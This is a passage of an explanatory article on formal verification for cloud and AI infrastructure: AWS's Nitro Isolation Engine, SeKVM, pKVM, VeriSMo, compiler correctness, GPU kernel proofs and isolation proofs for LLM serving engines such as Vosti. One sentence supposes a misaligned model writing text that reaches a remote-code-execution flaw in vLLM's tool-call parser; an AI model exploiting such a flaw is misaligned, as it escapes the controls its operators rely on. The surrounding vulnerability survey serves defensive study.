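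The proof also assumes that the Rust compiler and the hardware are correct. On some processors, seL4's proof doesn't have to assume a correct compiler, because it covers the compiled code as well. AWS's proof is about μRust, a subset of Rust whose meaning the engineers defined in Isabelle. They left out advanced features such as traits and dynamic dispatch (choosing at run time which function to call) and wrote the engine without them. This makes the reasoning simpler, but the compiler must still produce instructions that behave as defined in Isabelle.

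*Isabelle/HOL* notes that the proof also rests on a specification of the Graviton5 architecture. This specification has to be accurate. For example, processors keep recent address translations in a cache, so removing a page from a guest's table does not immediately end the guest's access. The hypervisor must also tell the processor to discard the cached entry. If the specification left out this cache, engineers could prove that a guest had lost access to a page that it could still read. AWS generated executable programs from its specifications and used them in conformance tests to look for mismatches between the specifications and reality. Such tests can expose errors in a specification but cannot prove it accurate.

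Graviton5 has 192 cores, and several of them may enter the engine at the same moment. The best-known earlier proof, that of seL4, avoided this problem because none of its theorems covers more than one core. AWS used two other tools, Iris and Verus, to prove the engine's locks, mutexes and barriers correct. *Developing provably correct Rust code with Verus* (Parno, 2026) also lists key components of the engine among Amazon's uses of Verus. Isabelle does not check proofs from either tool, so people have to make sure that what Iris or Verus proves about a lock matches what the main proof assumes about it. Amazon Science has promised a later article on how the team reasons about concurrent code.

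None of the four properties concerns timing or availability. Timing leaks therefore remain possible, as they do in seL4, and the Nitro Hypervisor, which controls scheduling, can keep a guest from running.

The other large gap is the lack of independent review. In January, InfoQ (2026) reported that AWS would give customers access to the engine's code and proofs. At the launch, Saidi still described third-party access as a plan. Researchers can study the method in AutoCorrode, AWS's open-source general proof library, but to confirm the result they would need to run the engine's proof and, above all, read its theorem statements. The consultancy NCC Group reviewed the Nitro System's security claims in 2023, before the engine existed.

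### SeKVM, pKVM and VeriSMo

Before AWS shrank the privileged part of its hypervisor and verified what remained, Columbia Engineering had done the same with KVM, the hypervisor built into Linux. Its version, SeKVM, announced in 2021, moves the protection of virtual machines into a core of a little under 4,000 lines and treats the rest of KVM and the host's Linux kernel as untrusted. An unverified Arm prototype from the same year, with a similar division, has about 5,800 lines in its protected part. These figures suggest that a few thousand lines are enough to enforce isolation on an Arm server, although a commercial product would probably need more.

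The SeKVM proof, written in Coq, establishes the confidentiality and integrity of virtual machines on a multiprocessor. The theorem covers only the core and the properties in its specification. Columbia's announcement described formal verification as showing that there are "no hidden security bugs to worry about", which is too strong a claim for SeKVM or any other system. Mulligan names SeKVM as an inspiration for the Isolation Engine. SeKVM remains a research system, so Columbia can claim to be first with the proof and AWS first with commercial deployment.

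Google's protected KVM (pKVM) is on far more devices, because Google ships it on Android phones. Slides from KVM Forum (2022) describe how Linux gives up its hypervisor privileges while the phone starts. The bootloader checks the Linux image, and Linux starts at the processor's hypervisor level. Linux leaves a small piece of code there, drops to a lower privilege level and sets aside memory for pKVM. A hypercall then makes pKVM build its own translation tables and a stage-two table for Linux, and pKVM removes its own memory from Linux's table. From then on, pKVM treats Linux as untrusted, and Linux can communicate with it only by hypercall. pKVM tracks who owns each page, as AWS's engine must.

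This arrangement protects a guest from a Linux kernel that an attacker compromises later, but only if Linux is sound during those first steps. Researchers have also proved much less about pKVM than about SeKVM. By 2025 they had proved parts of it, including a memory allocator, and had written a specification to test the running system against. So far no system is both widely deployed and completely proved, though the Isolation Engine comes closest.

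VeriSMo instead assumes that the hypervisor can't be trusted. It is a security module for confidential virtual machines, whose memory the hardware protects from the hypervisor. It runs inside the guest on AMD processors and provides services that the guest would normally get from the hypervisor, such as checking which code may run. Its developers used Verus to prove its functional correctness and the guest's confidentiality and integrity. Tan (2026), in *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, notes that VeriSMo was one of the best papers at OSDI 2024, a leading conference on operating systems.

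Such a proof is difficult because the hypervisor can interrupt the module between any two instructions and change parts of the machine's state. The engineers therefore have to treat the hypervisor as a hostile program running at the same time. The benefit is that the guest's owner does not have to trust the cloud provider's hypervisor for confidentiality, though they still have to trust the processor that encrypts the memory.

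| System | Verified part | What is proved | Use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nitro Isolation Engine | core beneath the Nitro Hypervisor | correctness, confidentiality and integrity for the covered calls | AWS machines with Graviton5 |
| SeKVM | core beneath Linux and KVM | confidentiality and integrity of virtual machines | research |
| pKVM | parts of the core beneath Android's Linux | correctness of some components | Android phones |
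| VeriSMo | module inside a confidential virtual machine | correctness, confidentiality and integrity of the guest | research |

### Does the engine run on machines with GPUs or Trainium chips?

AWS has announced the engine only for Graviton5-based instances (rented machines). The first types to use it, M9g and M9gd, are general-purpose machines without accelerators. AWS does not mention any instance type with GPUs or Trainium, Amazon's own AI chip, in its launch articles for the engine.

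This is unlikely to be an oversight, as the newest GPU machines on AWS show. Buck (2026), in *NVIDIA and AWS Bring Vera Rubin to General Availability on Amazon EC2*, announced the P7 series on 1 December 2026. Its largest systems, the UltraServers, use NVIDIA's Vera Rubin platform, which combines NVIDIA's own Arm processor, Vera, with the Rubin GPU. Since the host processor is not a Graviton5, AWS's announcements about the Isolation Engine do not apply to these systems. They do have the latest Nitro card, according to Haranas (2026), in *AWS re:Invent CEO Keynote*, but that card handles networking and other input and output, while the Isolation Engine runs on the host processor.

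It is less clear whether the engine runs on Trainium hosts. AWS describes Graviton as the host processor for Trainium but doesn't give a generation. 3DTested lists Intel Xeon hosts for the first version of the Trainium3 UltraServer and Graviton hosts for the second, also without a generation. If some of those hosts use Graviton5, the engine may already run on them, since Saidi described it as available on "all Graviton5-based instances", but AWS has not announced this. Even then, the theorems would not cover a guest's connection to its Trainium chips, because the proof does not include PCI device management.

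AWS makes broader claims about the Nitro System as a whole. AWSInsider (2024) quoted the company as saying that no Amazon employee has a mechanism to access data that customers send to an accelerator, on Trainium machines and several types of GPU machine. *Overview of the AWS Nitro System*, a presentation by an AWS vice president, says that confidentiality is enforced across AI accelerators "by design" (Wilson, 2026). These statements may well be true, but they rest on the design and on reviews of it rather than on a proof. A customer who reads them next to the announcement of a verified hypervisor could easily conclude that the proof covers GPU machines.

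For AI workloads, the engine currently protects mostly what runs on ordinary processors. That part of the work is growing, and The Mainstream's *AWS launches Graviton5 with 192 cores and formally verified VM isolation technology* reports that AWS is positioning Graviton5 for agentic AI. A developer could run gateways, data pipelines and the virtual machines in which agents execute code on Graviton5 and benefit from the theorems there. However, a large model's weights are held in accelerator memory while in use, on machines for which AWS has published no such proof. When a developer rents a whole server, no other tenant shares it, so the boundary that matters is the one between the guest and the software beneath it.

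### Devices that write to memory by themselves

Extending the engine to machines with accelerators would take more than porting it to another processor. In the mapping example, B's data was safe because A's instructions could reach only the pages in A's stage-two table. But a GPU reads and writes the host's memory by direct memory access, which the IOMMU controls with a separate set of tables. Unless those tables impose the same limits, A's GPU could reach B's data even if A's stage-two table is correct.

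Keeping the two sets of tables consistent is hardest when a page moves from one guest to another. Suppose the engine takes page p from guest A and gives it to guest B. It has to remove p from A's stage-two table and discard the cached translations. It must then do the same in the IOMMU's tables for every device that A controls, and wait for transfers already under way to finish. It can safely scrub the page and hand it over only after these steps. If it scrubs too early, A's GPU may write to p afterwards, and B would receive a page containing A's data. An isolation proof that covers only instructions on the processor would not reveal the mistake, because the processor did everything in the right order.

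In a proof without devices, memory changes only when a processor executes an instruction. With devices, memory can also change between any two instructions. The engineers must either show that every contract still holds despite these changes or prove that the IOMMU confines them to memory where they do no harm. Noninterference must also hold for the device's steps, not only the engine's. There is some precedent for having one small component control both page tables and IOMMU tables, since SeKVM's core controls the tables of the Arm version of the IOMMU.

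The problem is smaller on an ordinary AWS server because the server uses few kinds of device. AWS's *The components of the Nitro System* explains that Nitro cards, which are physically separate from the main board, provide all the input and output interfaces, including networking and storage. AWS designs these cards, so it knows how they behave and can restrict them. A GPU is much more complicated and runs the customer's own programs.

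An IOMMU also protects only the host's memory. The GPU has its own memory, which holds the weights and users' conversations, and the host's translation tables do not determine what happens inside it. Scrubbing all host memory does not clear the GPU's memory for the next customer. Accelerators in the largest machines also exchange data over direct links. 3DTested lists 144 Trainium3 chips in the second version of the UltraServer, connected so that any chip can reach any other. If two tenants shared such a machine, their separation would depend on how the operator had configured those links, so a proof of isolation would need to model the links and the firmware that manages them.

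AWS is better placed than most companies to write such models for Trainium, because it designs the accelerator, the Graviton processor and the Nitro cards. For GPUs, it would need detailed specifications from NVIDIA. Chong and colleagues list verifying the PCI code as future work, but that would only be a first step.

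## Can the compilers be trusted?

The theorems about the Nitro Isolation Engine concern its Rust source code and assume a correct compiler. If the compiler mistranslates that code, the theorems are still true of the source, but the machine runs a different program. Rereading the source won't reveal the fault, because the source is correct.

A compiler can mistranslate even a very small program. *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2011) gives the example of a five-line function that checks whether 1 is greater than 255. The version of the GCC compiler that shipped with Ubuntu Linux 8.04.1 translated it into code that returned true. The error is harmless in that function, but a copy routine also relies on a comparison of two numbers to stay inside its buffer. If the compiler mistranslated that comparison, the routine could overwrite adjacent memory even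 though its source code had been proved never to do so.

A compiler can also remove a safety check without making any mistake. The C standard lists 191 kinds of undefined behaviour, such as overflowing a signed integer, and lets the compiler do anything with a program that does any of these things. Yang and colleagues mention a routine cleanup of the code of Google's Native Client, a sandbox for untrusted code, that introduced an undefined operation. The compiler then turned one of the sandbox's checks into an instruction that does nothing. A proof about source code must therefore also show that the program has no undefined behaviour.

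Researchers have dealt with mistranslation in three ways: proving the compiler correct, checking each translation separately, and proving the compiled program directly.

### Proving the compiler

CompCert, the verified C compiler, comes with a theorem about every program it accepts. If it translates a source program S into assembly code A, and S does nothing undefined, then

B(A) ⊆ B(S)

where B(X) again stands for the set of behaviours X can show. This is the same kind of refinement that links seL4's C code to its specification, so it carries proofs about the source's behaviour over to the assembly. Behaviour here means inputs and outputs, so the theorem doesn't cover running time.

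According to Donaldson, CompCert is about 42,000 lines of Coq. About 6,000 of those lines are the compiler itself, and about 4,000 define the languages involved. The other 32,000 are the correctness proof, more than five lines for each line of compiler. That is a lot of work, but the same proof applies to every program compiled with CompCert.

CompCert's theorem stops at assembly code, which other tools turn into the file that the machine runs. The CakeML project, however, verifies a compiler for a functional programming language down to machine code, according to the encyclopaedia article *Compiler correctness*.

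The 2011 study by Yang and colleagues is still the best evidence that such proofs make a practical difference. Their tool, Csmith, writes random C programs that avoid undefined behaviour. A test harness compiles each program with several compilers and compares the results. If two results differ, at least one compiler is wrong. They reported more than 325 bugs in three years. Every compiler they tested, including CompCert, silently produced wrong code for some valid program, but CompCert's bugs were in parts without a proof. The blog post *A Clever Way to Find Compiler Bugs* (2019) quotes their finding that the optimisation bugs present in every other compiler were absent from CompCert, even after about six CPU-years of testing.

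CompCert's lead has probably narrowed since then. In a later test, GCC, Clang and CompCert each compiled a million random programs without a mistake. Csmith also generated no floating-point code in 2011, so the original study is a poor guide to numerical software. CompCert compiles only C, while serving engines are written mostly in Python, C++ and CUDA, NVIDIA's language for programming GPUs.

### Checking each translation

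Translation validation checks each translation instead of proving the compiler correct. A separate tool takes code from before and after a transformation and tries to prove that the new version refines the old one. The compiler can be as complicated as its developers like, and the check would work even if someone had sabotaged the compiler. But the check has to succeed again for each new translation. The toolchain that connects seL4's C code to its machine code works this way. *A Deep Dive into seL4's Binary Verification Story* (Spinale, 2025) dates the toolchain's completion to 2013.

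Alive2 does the same for LLVM, the framework behind Clang and the Rust compiler. Suppose a compiler replaces the test (x + 1) > x with "true", where x is a 32-bit number. If x is unsigned, this is wrong, because at x = 2³² − 1 the sum wraps round to 0. If x is signed, the replacement is allowed. The test could be false only if the addition overflowed, and the original program's result is undefined in that case, so the new program may return anything. Alive2 translates such replacements into formulas, and an automatic solver looks for an input that breaks the refinement. If there is none, the transformation is correct.

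*LLVM Translation Validation Automated with Large Language Models and Lean* (Liao, Xu and colleagues, 2026), which introduces the tool Trivet, describes the limits of Alive2. Alive2 can time out on long or complicated code. It checks one integer width at a time, and it follows loops only to a fixed depth, so it misses faults that first appear in later iterations.

Trivet splits the proof into cases according to where the original code could misbehave. It settles the routine cases itself and leaves the rest to a language model. In parallel, it asks the model for a counterexample, and Lean checks whichever answer arrives first. Liao and colleagues tested Trivet on 148 transformations, half of them invalid, and it settled all but one of the invalid ones. Alive2 proved 20 of the 30 valid transformations that had fixed widths and no loops, and timed out on the other 10. But these are small fragments,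 and Trivet handles only a restricted class of loops, so it is still some way from working on whole programs.

### Proving the binary

Engineers can also prove what they need directly about the finished machine code, as the xv6 researchers did. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) argues for this approach. A compiler bug cannot undermine such a proof, because the proof is about the compiler's output. The method also works for programs in any language, including hand-optimised machine code that source-level tools can't handle. The proofs are longer, but people only have to review the theorem and the model of the processor.

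Zellic, a security company, and its partner V12 started work in mid-September 2026 and published their first result on 30 October. They believe it is the first machine-checked proof about complete runs of a 64-bit x86 Linux program built with glibc, the standard C library on most Linux systems. Earlier work by Anthropic and the company Theorem covered RISC-V programs with a simpler library, musl.

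The choice of C library affects how much code there is to verify. Before a program's own code begins, glibc sets up memory and selects versions of common routines to suit the processor. The string-comparison routine it selected here has 316 instructions and 45 jumps. The musl version for RISC-V has 14 instructions and 4 jumps.

The theorem covers every run, from the moment Linux loads the program until it exits. Any run that reaches the program's main function ends in the specified way. A run may crash or get stuck while glibc starts up, but the theorem restricts what it can output before that.

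The proof assumes that the processor matches the one in the developers' test machine, that Linux grants the program's requests for memory, and that nothing outside the process interferes with it. The model also covers only single-threaded programs with all their libraries built in. It is far from covering a serving engine, which has several processes, many threads and libraries that load while it runs. Each new release would also need a new proof, because it would be a new binary.

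### Why accelerators are harder

The thousands of threads in a GPU kernel share memory, and the compiler and the chip may reorder their reads and writes to save time. Suppose one thread writes a result and then sets a flag to show that the result is ready. Another thread may read the new flag but still read the old result, unless the program contains the right synchronisation instructions. The compiler has to preserve every ordering that the program relies on, and proving that it does requires considering every ordering that the rules allow.

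Arithmetic causes a different problem. Accelerators compute with floating-point numbers, which keep a fixed number of significant digits and round off the rest. In the common 32-bit format, neighbouring numbers around 100 million are 8 apart. The result of a sum can therefore depend on the order of the additions:

(100,000,000 + (−100,000,000)) + 1 = 1

100,000,000 + ((−100,000,000) + 1) = 0

In the second line, the bracket should equal −99,999,999, but the format can't represent that number and rounds it back to −100,000,000. Accelerators add up thousands of products in whatever order suits the hardware, so two reasonable translations of the same model can give slightly different answers. Requiring identical results would therefore reject good compilers, but allowing small differences may let real faults through. Donaldson found an extreme case in graphics programming languages, which specify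 precision so loosely that a program has no single correct image. He concluded that nobody could formally verify a compiler against such a specification.

Accelerator makers also keep part of the translation private. CUDA compilers produce PTX, an intermediate language that is meant to stay stable across GPU generations, according to NVIDIA's *Parallel Thread Execution ISA Version 9.0*. NVIDIA's compiler, ptxas, then turns PTX into SASS, the instructions the chip executes. NVIDIA documents PTX in detail, but Koska, Koska and Koska (2026) point out in *Formalizing PTX in Lean to Prove GPU Kernel Correctness* that the company does not fully document SASS.

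### Compiler bugs in production

The compiler bug that affected Claude Haiku 3.5 in 2025 made its answers worse without causing a crash. Anthropic's account, *A postmortem of three recent issues*, describes a mismatch between 16-bit and 32-bit arithmetic, so that steps which should have agreed on the most probable next token could disagree. The miscompiled step, approximate top-k, picks out the most probable tokens quickly but doesn't guarantee an exact answer. Anthropic switched to the exact version. Two unrelated faults were degrading other Claude models at about the same time, and InfoQ quotes Anthropic as saying that the mixture of reports "didn't point to any single cause".

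Google's engineers have since shown that bugs like this are common in XLA, the compiler involved. *XLA from the Trenches* (Cano, Saadat and colleagues, 2026) reports that a testing campaign on the version for Google's TPU chips led to fixes for more than 142 bugs, with another 103 fixes under review. Most of the bugs silently produced wrong numbers. XLA already had nearly 200,000 test cases, but operations, data sizes and memory layouts can be combined in far more ways than that. Some faults also show up only after weeks of training, which is too expensive to repeat as a test.

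One of them resembles the Claude bug. A program rounded a number to 16 bits and subtracted the result from the original to record the rounding error. XLA kept everything at 32 bits and skipped the rounding, so the recorded error was always zero. When engineers split the program up to look for the fault, the intermediate values were stored in memory at 16 bits, so the rounding came back and the bug disappeared.

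Another bug, unrelated to rounding, made XLA overwrite an extra array element. A program wrote one value to position 5 of a 300-element array. XLA carried out the write by comparing 5 with a list of all the positions, but it stored that list in 8-bit numbers, which repeat after 256 values. Position 261 was therefore also stored as 5, and XLA overwrote it too. A postcondition requiring the rest of the array to stay unchanged would have ruled this out. Many of the bugs that Cano and colleagues list concern indices, masks and loop counts, where the right answer is exact and floating-point rounding doesn't complicate a proof.

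It has been possible for a while to formally verify part of XLA. Its algebraic simplifier contains hundreds of rules for replacing one group of operations with another that needs less computation, and developers had relied on unit tests to check them. A comment in the code about one difficult case reads "we cowardly refuse to think about it". *TensorRight* (Arora, Lu et al., 2025) examined 175 of these rules and automatically proved 115 of them for tensors (arrays of numbers) of any size and with any number of dimensions.

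Testing a few sizes is not enough. One of their examples is a proposed rule that is correct for lists but wrong for tables. Given the list a, b, c, d, one side of the rule keeps the first half and sets everything after the first element to zero, which gives a, 0. The other side keeps every second element, a and c, and does the same, which also gives a, 0. In a table, however, both sides set to zero only the elements whose row and column indices, counted from 0, are both at least 1. Nothing in the top row is set to zero, so a top row of a, b, c, d becomes a, b on one side and a, c on the other.

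There are infinitely many possible numbers of dimensions, so Arora and colleagues proved that each rule has a limit beyond which extra dimensions cannot reveal a new error. A solver then only has to check the cases up to that limit, which took less than a second for almost all the rules.

TensorRight would help with only some of XLA's bugs. In the campaign by Cano and colleagues, 25 per cent of the defects were in the simplifiers and similar rewriting steps, while 43 per cent were in the lowest layer, which maps operations onto the chip's registers and memory. TensorRight also proves only the version of a rule that users write in its own language, so XLA's C++ code could still implement a correct rule incorrectly.

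Verifying all of XLA the way CompCert's developers verified their compiler would be far harder. Cano and colleagues cite Axon, a 2026 compiler that Martin Rinard verified in Lean using Claude Code, but they chose to rely on testing. They also found that AI agents writing fixes failed mainly on assumptions known only to a maintainer. Anyone attempting a proof would first have to write those assumptions down.

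### Proving GPU kernels

GPUVerify, which Donaldson and colleagues began in 2011, proves that a GPU kernel has no data races. A data race occurs when two threads use the same memory location, at least one writes to it, and nothing determines which goes first. Most kernels at the time synchronised only at barriers, points where each thread waits for the others. A race-free kernel of this kind gives the same result whatever order its threads run in, so GPUVerify needs to examine only one order. Since a race always involves two threads, the tool can check an arbitrary pair and treat the other threads' effects as unknown.

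This worked for most of the GPU kernels in public benchmark collections. But treating the other threads as unknown caused false alarms whenever safety depended on values those threads had written. The automatic solvers were also unpredictable.

Donaldson's audiences often asked whether they could trust the GPU compiler. He later tested compilers and found that they mostly could not. An adaptation of Csmith found more than 50 bugs in compilers for OpenCL, a language for GPUs. GraphicsFuzz, a later tool for graphics compilers, found faults in every combination of GPU and driver that his group tried. One fault let a malicious web page capture the contents of other browser tabs on a Samsung phone, so faults in this layer can break isolation as well as cause arithmetic errors.

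Koska and colleagues, of the company SF Tensor, go beyond data races and prove that GPU kernels compute the right result. Their Lean model describes what a PTX program may do. It treats each thread as a simple step-by-step machine whose memory reads can initially return any value. It then discards combinations of values that break any of NVIDIA's memory-ordering rules except two, which it leaves out. The model therefore keeps some combinations that NVIDIA forbids, which can make a proof harder but cannot make it wrong. Where NVIDIA's documentation is ambiguous, they also allow more outcomes, so a misreading is more likely to block a valid proof than to let through a false one.

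In their smallest example, two threads divide work using a shared counter that starts at 0. Each thread adds 1 to the counter and receives its previous value. The thread that receives 0 writes 1 to x, and the thread that receives 1 writes 2 to y. The additions are atomic, meaning that nothing can come between reading the old value and writing the new one, so one thread must receive 0 and the other 1. Either thread may receive 0, but when both have finished, x is always 1, y is 2 and the counter is 2. GPUVerify's abstraction would probably fail on this example because it discards what the other thread wrote.

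They also proved several more realistic GPU kernels, including simple versions of matrix multiplication and FlashAttention, a widely used method for computing a language model's attention step. Together these kernels have 454 instructions and 34,034 lines of proof, or about 75 lines per instruction. One matrix multiplication accounts for half the total because it copies data in the background while it calculates.

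The researchers wrote these GPU kernels by hand to keep them simple, and a compiler's output would be harder to prove correct. They assume that the kernels contain no undefined behaviour and that ptxas and the chip work correctly. They do not prove that the programs always finish. Their most important simplification is to treat floating-point numbers as exact real numbers. In that model, both sums in the three-number example equal 1.

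*Proving LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Correct and Safe* (Browne, Lee and Salvi, 2026) uses actual 32-bit arithmetic in its proofs. A language model writes a GPU kernel for a given calculation. A fixed translator turns the kernel into a sequential program in Lean, where the model tries to prove that this program matches the original calculation bit for bit. A separate tool, VerCors, checks that threads do not interfere with one another. In one run over 30 standard problems, Claude Opus 5 passed both checks on 22, and GPT-5.6 Terra on 11.

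Some of the rejected GPU kernels were wrong in ways that a proof over real numbers could not detect. For instance, Claude at first wrote a function that returned negative zero where the reference returns positive zero, a distinction that exists in floating-point arithmetic but not in the real numbers. GPT's version of softmax, which turns scores into probabilities, ignored invalid values that the reference would have passed on. The second fault is probably more serious, because an invalid value is often the first sign that a calculation has gone wrong.

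Bit-for-bit equality makes the order of additions part of the specification, so it rules out many of the rearrangements that make GPU kernels fast. Koska and colleagues can accept any order, but they cannot tell whether rounding has ruined the result. Operators would probably prefer an intermediate guarantee, that the result stays within an acceptable distance of the exact one, but neither project proves that.

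Both projects also trust NVIDIA's compiler. Koska and colleagues suggest modelling SASS directly, which would be the GPU counterpart of Zellic's proof and would remove ptxas from the trusted computing base. SASS is not fully documented, so researchers would have to work out what many instructions do by experiment, which is risky. *An SMT Formalization of Mixed-Precision Matrix Multiplication* (2025) found that earlier descriptions of Tensor Cores, the matrix-multiplication units in NVIDIA's GPUs, had been pieced together from tests and differed subtly from what the hardware does.

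## How much of the software that trains and serves models has been proved?

A GPU kernel that has been proved correct still produces a wrong answer if the serving engine gives it another customer's data. Proofs about serving engines are very new. *Vosti* (Qin, Du and colleagues, September 2026) presents an engine with a machine-checked proof that other users' requests cannot change the numbers it computes for a given user. The engine is a research system that runs on a single GPU. Two widely used engines, vLLM and SGLang, have modes meant to give similar stability, but according to Qin and colleagues these modes lack a formal specification of the whole system, which a proof would need.

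### Bugs and break-ins

*A First Look at Bugs in LLM Inference Engines* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) classified 929 bugs reported up to December 2024 in five open-source engines, including vLLM and NVIDIA's TensorRT-LLM. About 65 per cent of the bugs crashed the engine and 13 per cent made it produce wrong output. Only 1 per cent were silent errors, but the true share is probably much higher because the sample includes only bugs that somebody noticed.

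The causes matter more for verification. In 41 per cent of cases the code itself was wrong, most often because someone had implemented an algorithm incorrectly. A proof of functional correctness should catch these. Another 29 per cent came from the environment, such as a library that had changed or a chip the engine didn't properly support. A proof would normally assume a working environment, so it would have prevented few of these. Faults in handling several requests at once were rarer, at 39 bugs, but they are closer to a security problem. In one, workers in the engine llama.cpp interfered with one another because they all shared a variable that held part of the sampler's state.

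*Beyond Microservices* (2026) summarises another analysis, of vLLM and the Transformers library, in which the existing tests had missed most bugs and about 40 per cent of bugs came from misuse of programming interfaces.

Most of the published security flaws are of familiar types. *LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild* (2026) examined 295 security advisories for software packages related to language models, a much broader group than serving engines. Code injection was the most common weakness, with 24 occurrences, followed by command injection and unsafe deserialisation with 22 each. None of the weaknesses was specific to language models.

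Deserialisation means rebuilding a program's objects from bytes in a file or message. Some formats, including Python's pickle, can carry instructions as well as data, so a program that loads a hostile file may run an attacker's code. *Here is a GIFT* (2026) cites two flaws in the code that vLLM's components use to communicate with each other. Both let an attacker run code remotely, and at least one involved pickle. The attacker's code would run inside software that handles users' conversations and, in some processes, the weights. The usual remedy is a format that can hold only data. Keeping vLLM's machines on an isolated network, as vLLM advises, also helps against outsiders, but less against an insider already on that network.

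Weak authentication makes such flaws worse. *Here is a GIFT* also cites a flaw in NVIDIA's Triton server, another serving product, that let an attacker run code before logging in. A server can reduce this risk by authenticating the sender before it processes anything else. Liu and colleagues found only four bugs in which an engine released memory or other resources incorrectly, but they single these out because such bugs can corrupt memory and create security vulnerabilities.

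*Towards Demystifying and Repairing LLM-in-the-Loop Vulnerabilities* (2026) cites an advisory about a 2025 remote code execution flaw in vLLM's tool-call parser for the model Qwen3-Coder. This parser turns parts of the text a model writes into requests to other programs. A misaligned model, or an outsider who can influence what a model writes, can therefore reach a flaw there without first getting past the operating system.

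The properties that would rule out most of these flaws are easy to state. For example, a loader should return either data or an error and change nothing else. Engineers can specify that without knowing anything about language models.

### When one user's request affects another's

Some flaws appear only when several users' requests overlap. To look for them, Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) built GRIEF, a fuzzer described in *Continuous Discovery of Vulnerabilities in LLM Serving Systems with Fuzzing*. It sends a running server timed sequences of valid requests and watches for crashes, delays and changed answers. They ran it for eight hours each on vLLM and SGLang, with a very small model. They report 15 potential vulnerabilities, although their breakdown by type accounts for only 13. Developers have confirmed ten, including all seven isolation failures.

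In one isolation failure, a request reused stale data from another user's request, and the model's answer included, without hedging, a value from that user's text. A performance flaw in vLLM let one request make other users wait 1,361 times as long for their answers to start, and then stop those answers completely, while the server reported no error. In SGLang, individually valid requests could crash the scheduler when it combined them in a batch. An attacker needs only an ordinary customer's access to cause any of these failures.

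GRIEF has to distinguish contamination from harmless rounding differences, which can change the output when two tokens are almost equally likely. When a replay gives a different answer, GRIEF checks the first token that differs. If the original token was nearly as probable as the new one, GRIEF classifies the difference as rounding. This avoids false alarms, but it would also miss contamination slight enough to look like rounding.

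### The next token as a specification

A proof needs a precise statement of the right answer, and inference has one. Donaldson calls this unusual for a large software system. Let W be the model's weights and x₁, …, xₜ the tokens so far. The model computes a score, called a logit, for every token that could come next:

logits = F(W, x₁, …, xₜ)

A sampler then picks the next token from these scores using a stored random state, so the same scores and state always give the same token. The function F repeats a fixed series of matrix operations and a few other steps in each layer. A short, slow program can define F completely, whereas Linux has no comparable definition.

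The formula is also useful for security because it does not include other users, batches or memory pages. If any of these changes the logits, the engine has made an error.

The definition of F has to specify how the arithmetic rounds, which is difficult for the same reasons as in compiler proofs. Some models also don't fit the formula. In a mixture-of-experts model, each token goes to a few of many sub-networks called experts. Qin and colleagues note that some designs limit how many tokens an expert accepts, so a token's treatment can depend on what other users have sent. An engine could run such a model exactly as designed and still let one user's text affect another's answer. F also excludes the code around the model, including tool-call parsers.

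### Two requests that share a cache

A simple program that evaluates F from the beginning for every new token would be far too slow. For each earlier token, the model needs two sets of numbers, called keys and values, and engines store them in a KV cache. The models in question read text from left to right, so the keys and values at position p depend only on the tokens up to p:

kv(W, x₁, …, xₚ)

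Three optimisations make the cache efficient but also make the proof harder. Paged attention divides the cache into pages that can be stored anywhere in GPU memory and uses a table to record where each conversation's pages are. Prefix caching lets requests that begin with the same text share pages. Continuous batching lets requests join or leave the shared computation at any step.

Suppose user A sends "Translate: good morning" and user B sends "Translate: thank you". Each word is one token, as is the colon, and each page holds two tokens. The page numbers follow an illustration by Qin and colleagues.

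| Page | Tokens | Used by |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | Translate, : | A and B |
| 2 | good, morning | A |
| 9 | thank, you | B |

The proof rests on an invariant: every cached entry equals the value that the model would compute from scratch. If slot(p) is the place in memory where the engine keeps position p of a conversation, then

cache[slot(p)] = kv(W, x₁, …, xₚ)

for every conversation in the cache, including finished ones whose pages the engine has kept. An empty cache satisfies this. The engineers then have to show that every operation preserves it.

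Sharing page 7 is safe because both requests begin with the same tokens. But if someone sends "Summarise: good morning", the engine must not reuse page 2, even though its two tokens match. The keys and values for "good morning" also depend on the words before them, so the engine has to compare the whole text from the beginning. Engines usually find candidate pages by a hash, a short fingerprint of the text, but two different texts can occasionally have the same hash. Vosti also searches by hash, but before reusing a page it checks the tokens, the page's depth in the text, and its parent, the page before it.

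As the engine generates A's translation, it stores new keys and values. If it stored them in page 7, it would corrupt B's conversation. The proof must also show that shared pages never change and that no two requests write to the same place.

Discarding pages can cause a subtler error. Suppose both users have finished and memory is short. The engine may discard page 2, but it must keep page 7 for as long as it keeps page 9. If it reused page 7 for "Summarise:", page 9 would still have page 7 as its parent, so a request for "Summarise: thank you" would match both pages and receive keys and values computed for "Translate: thank you". The answer could be wrong even though every check succeeded. Vosti prevents this by discarding only pages that no other page follows.

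If B's request arrives while the engine is still computing page 7 for A, the page exists but its contents aren't ready. Vosti looks for reusable pages before it registers any that the current step will produce, so B can't share page 7 until the next step.

With batching, the GPU processes tokens from requests A and B together as rows of one matrix. The proof has to show that A's row is bit-for bit identical to what it would be if A were processed alone. It must also show that the engine returns each row's result to the right request, because an error of one position would send A's next token to B.

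If all of this holds, induction over the engine's steps shows that the logits for A are always F(W, A's text), whatever B does. A request that picks up stale data, as in GRIEF's findings, breaks the invariant, because the cached entry no longer matches the conversation that uses it.

### What Vosti's theorem covers

Qin and colleagues proved a property they call determinism. If two runs of the engine have the same weights and configuration, and each receives a request with the same prompt and random state, then the logits for those requests are identical bit for bit at every position that both runs reach. Everything else may differ, including the engine's other users and what they send.

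This is also a strong isolation property, because A's output cannot reveal B's text and B cannot tamper with A's answer. It has the same structure as the noninterference theorem for Amazon's Nitro Isolation Engine. Qin and colleagues' theorem allows one run to be further along than the other, so it doesn't cover timing. It would not rule out an attack they cite from earlier research, which reconstructed other users' prompts from the order in which a server with a shared cache handled requests.

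The proof has two parts. The first uses Verus, the verification tool used for the Atmosphere OS kernel, to check that the Rust engine maintains the cache invariant. This part assumes that each GPU kernel processes a request's data the same way in any batch. The second uses a separate tool to prove that assumption by matching the operations of two runs and showing that they happen in the same order on the same inputs. The kernels are written in Triton, a language unrelated to NVIDIA's server of the same name.

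The engine has about 14,000 lines of code and 65,000 lines of proof, or four to five lines of proof per line of code. seL4's ratio was about 19, though its proof establishes full functional correctness. Verus checks the whole engine in 53 seconds on a 64-core server, so the developers can recheck it after every change.

Qin and colleagues also tested how stable production engines are. They computed the same logits under different conditions and counted exact matches. These are the results for Gemma 3 4B, a small open model, with the production engines using an attention implementation called FlashAttention 3:

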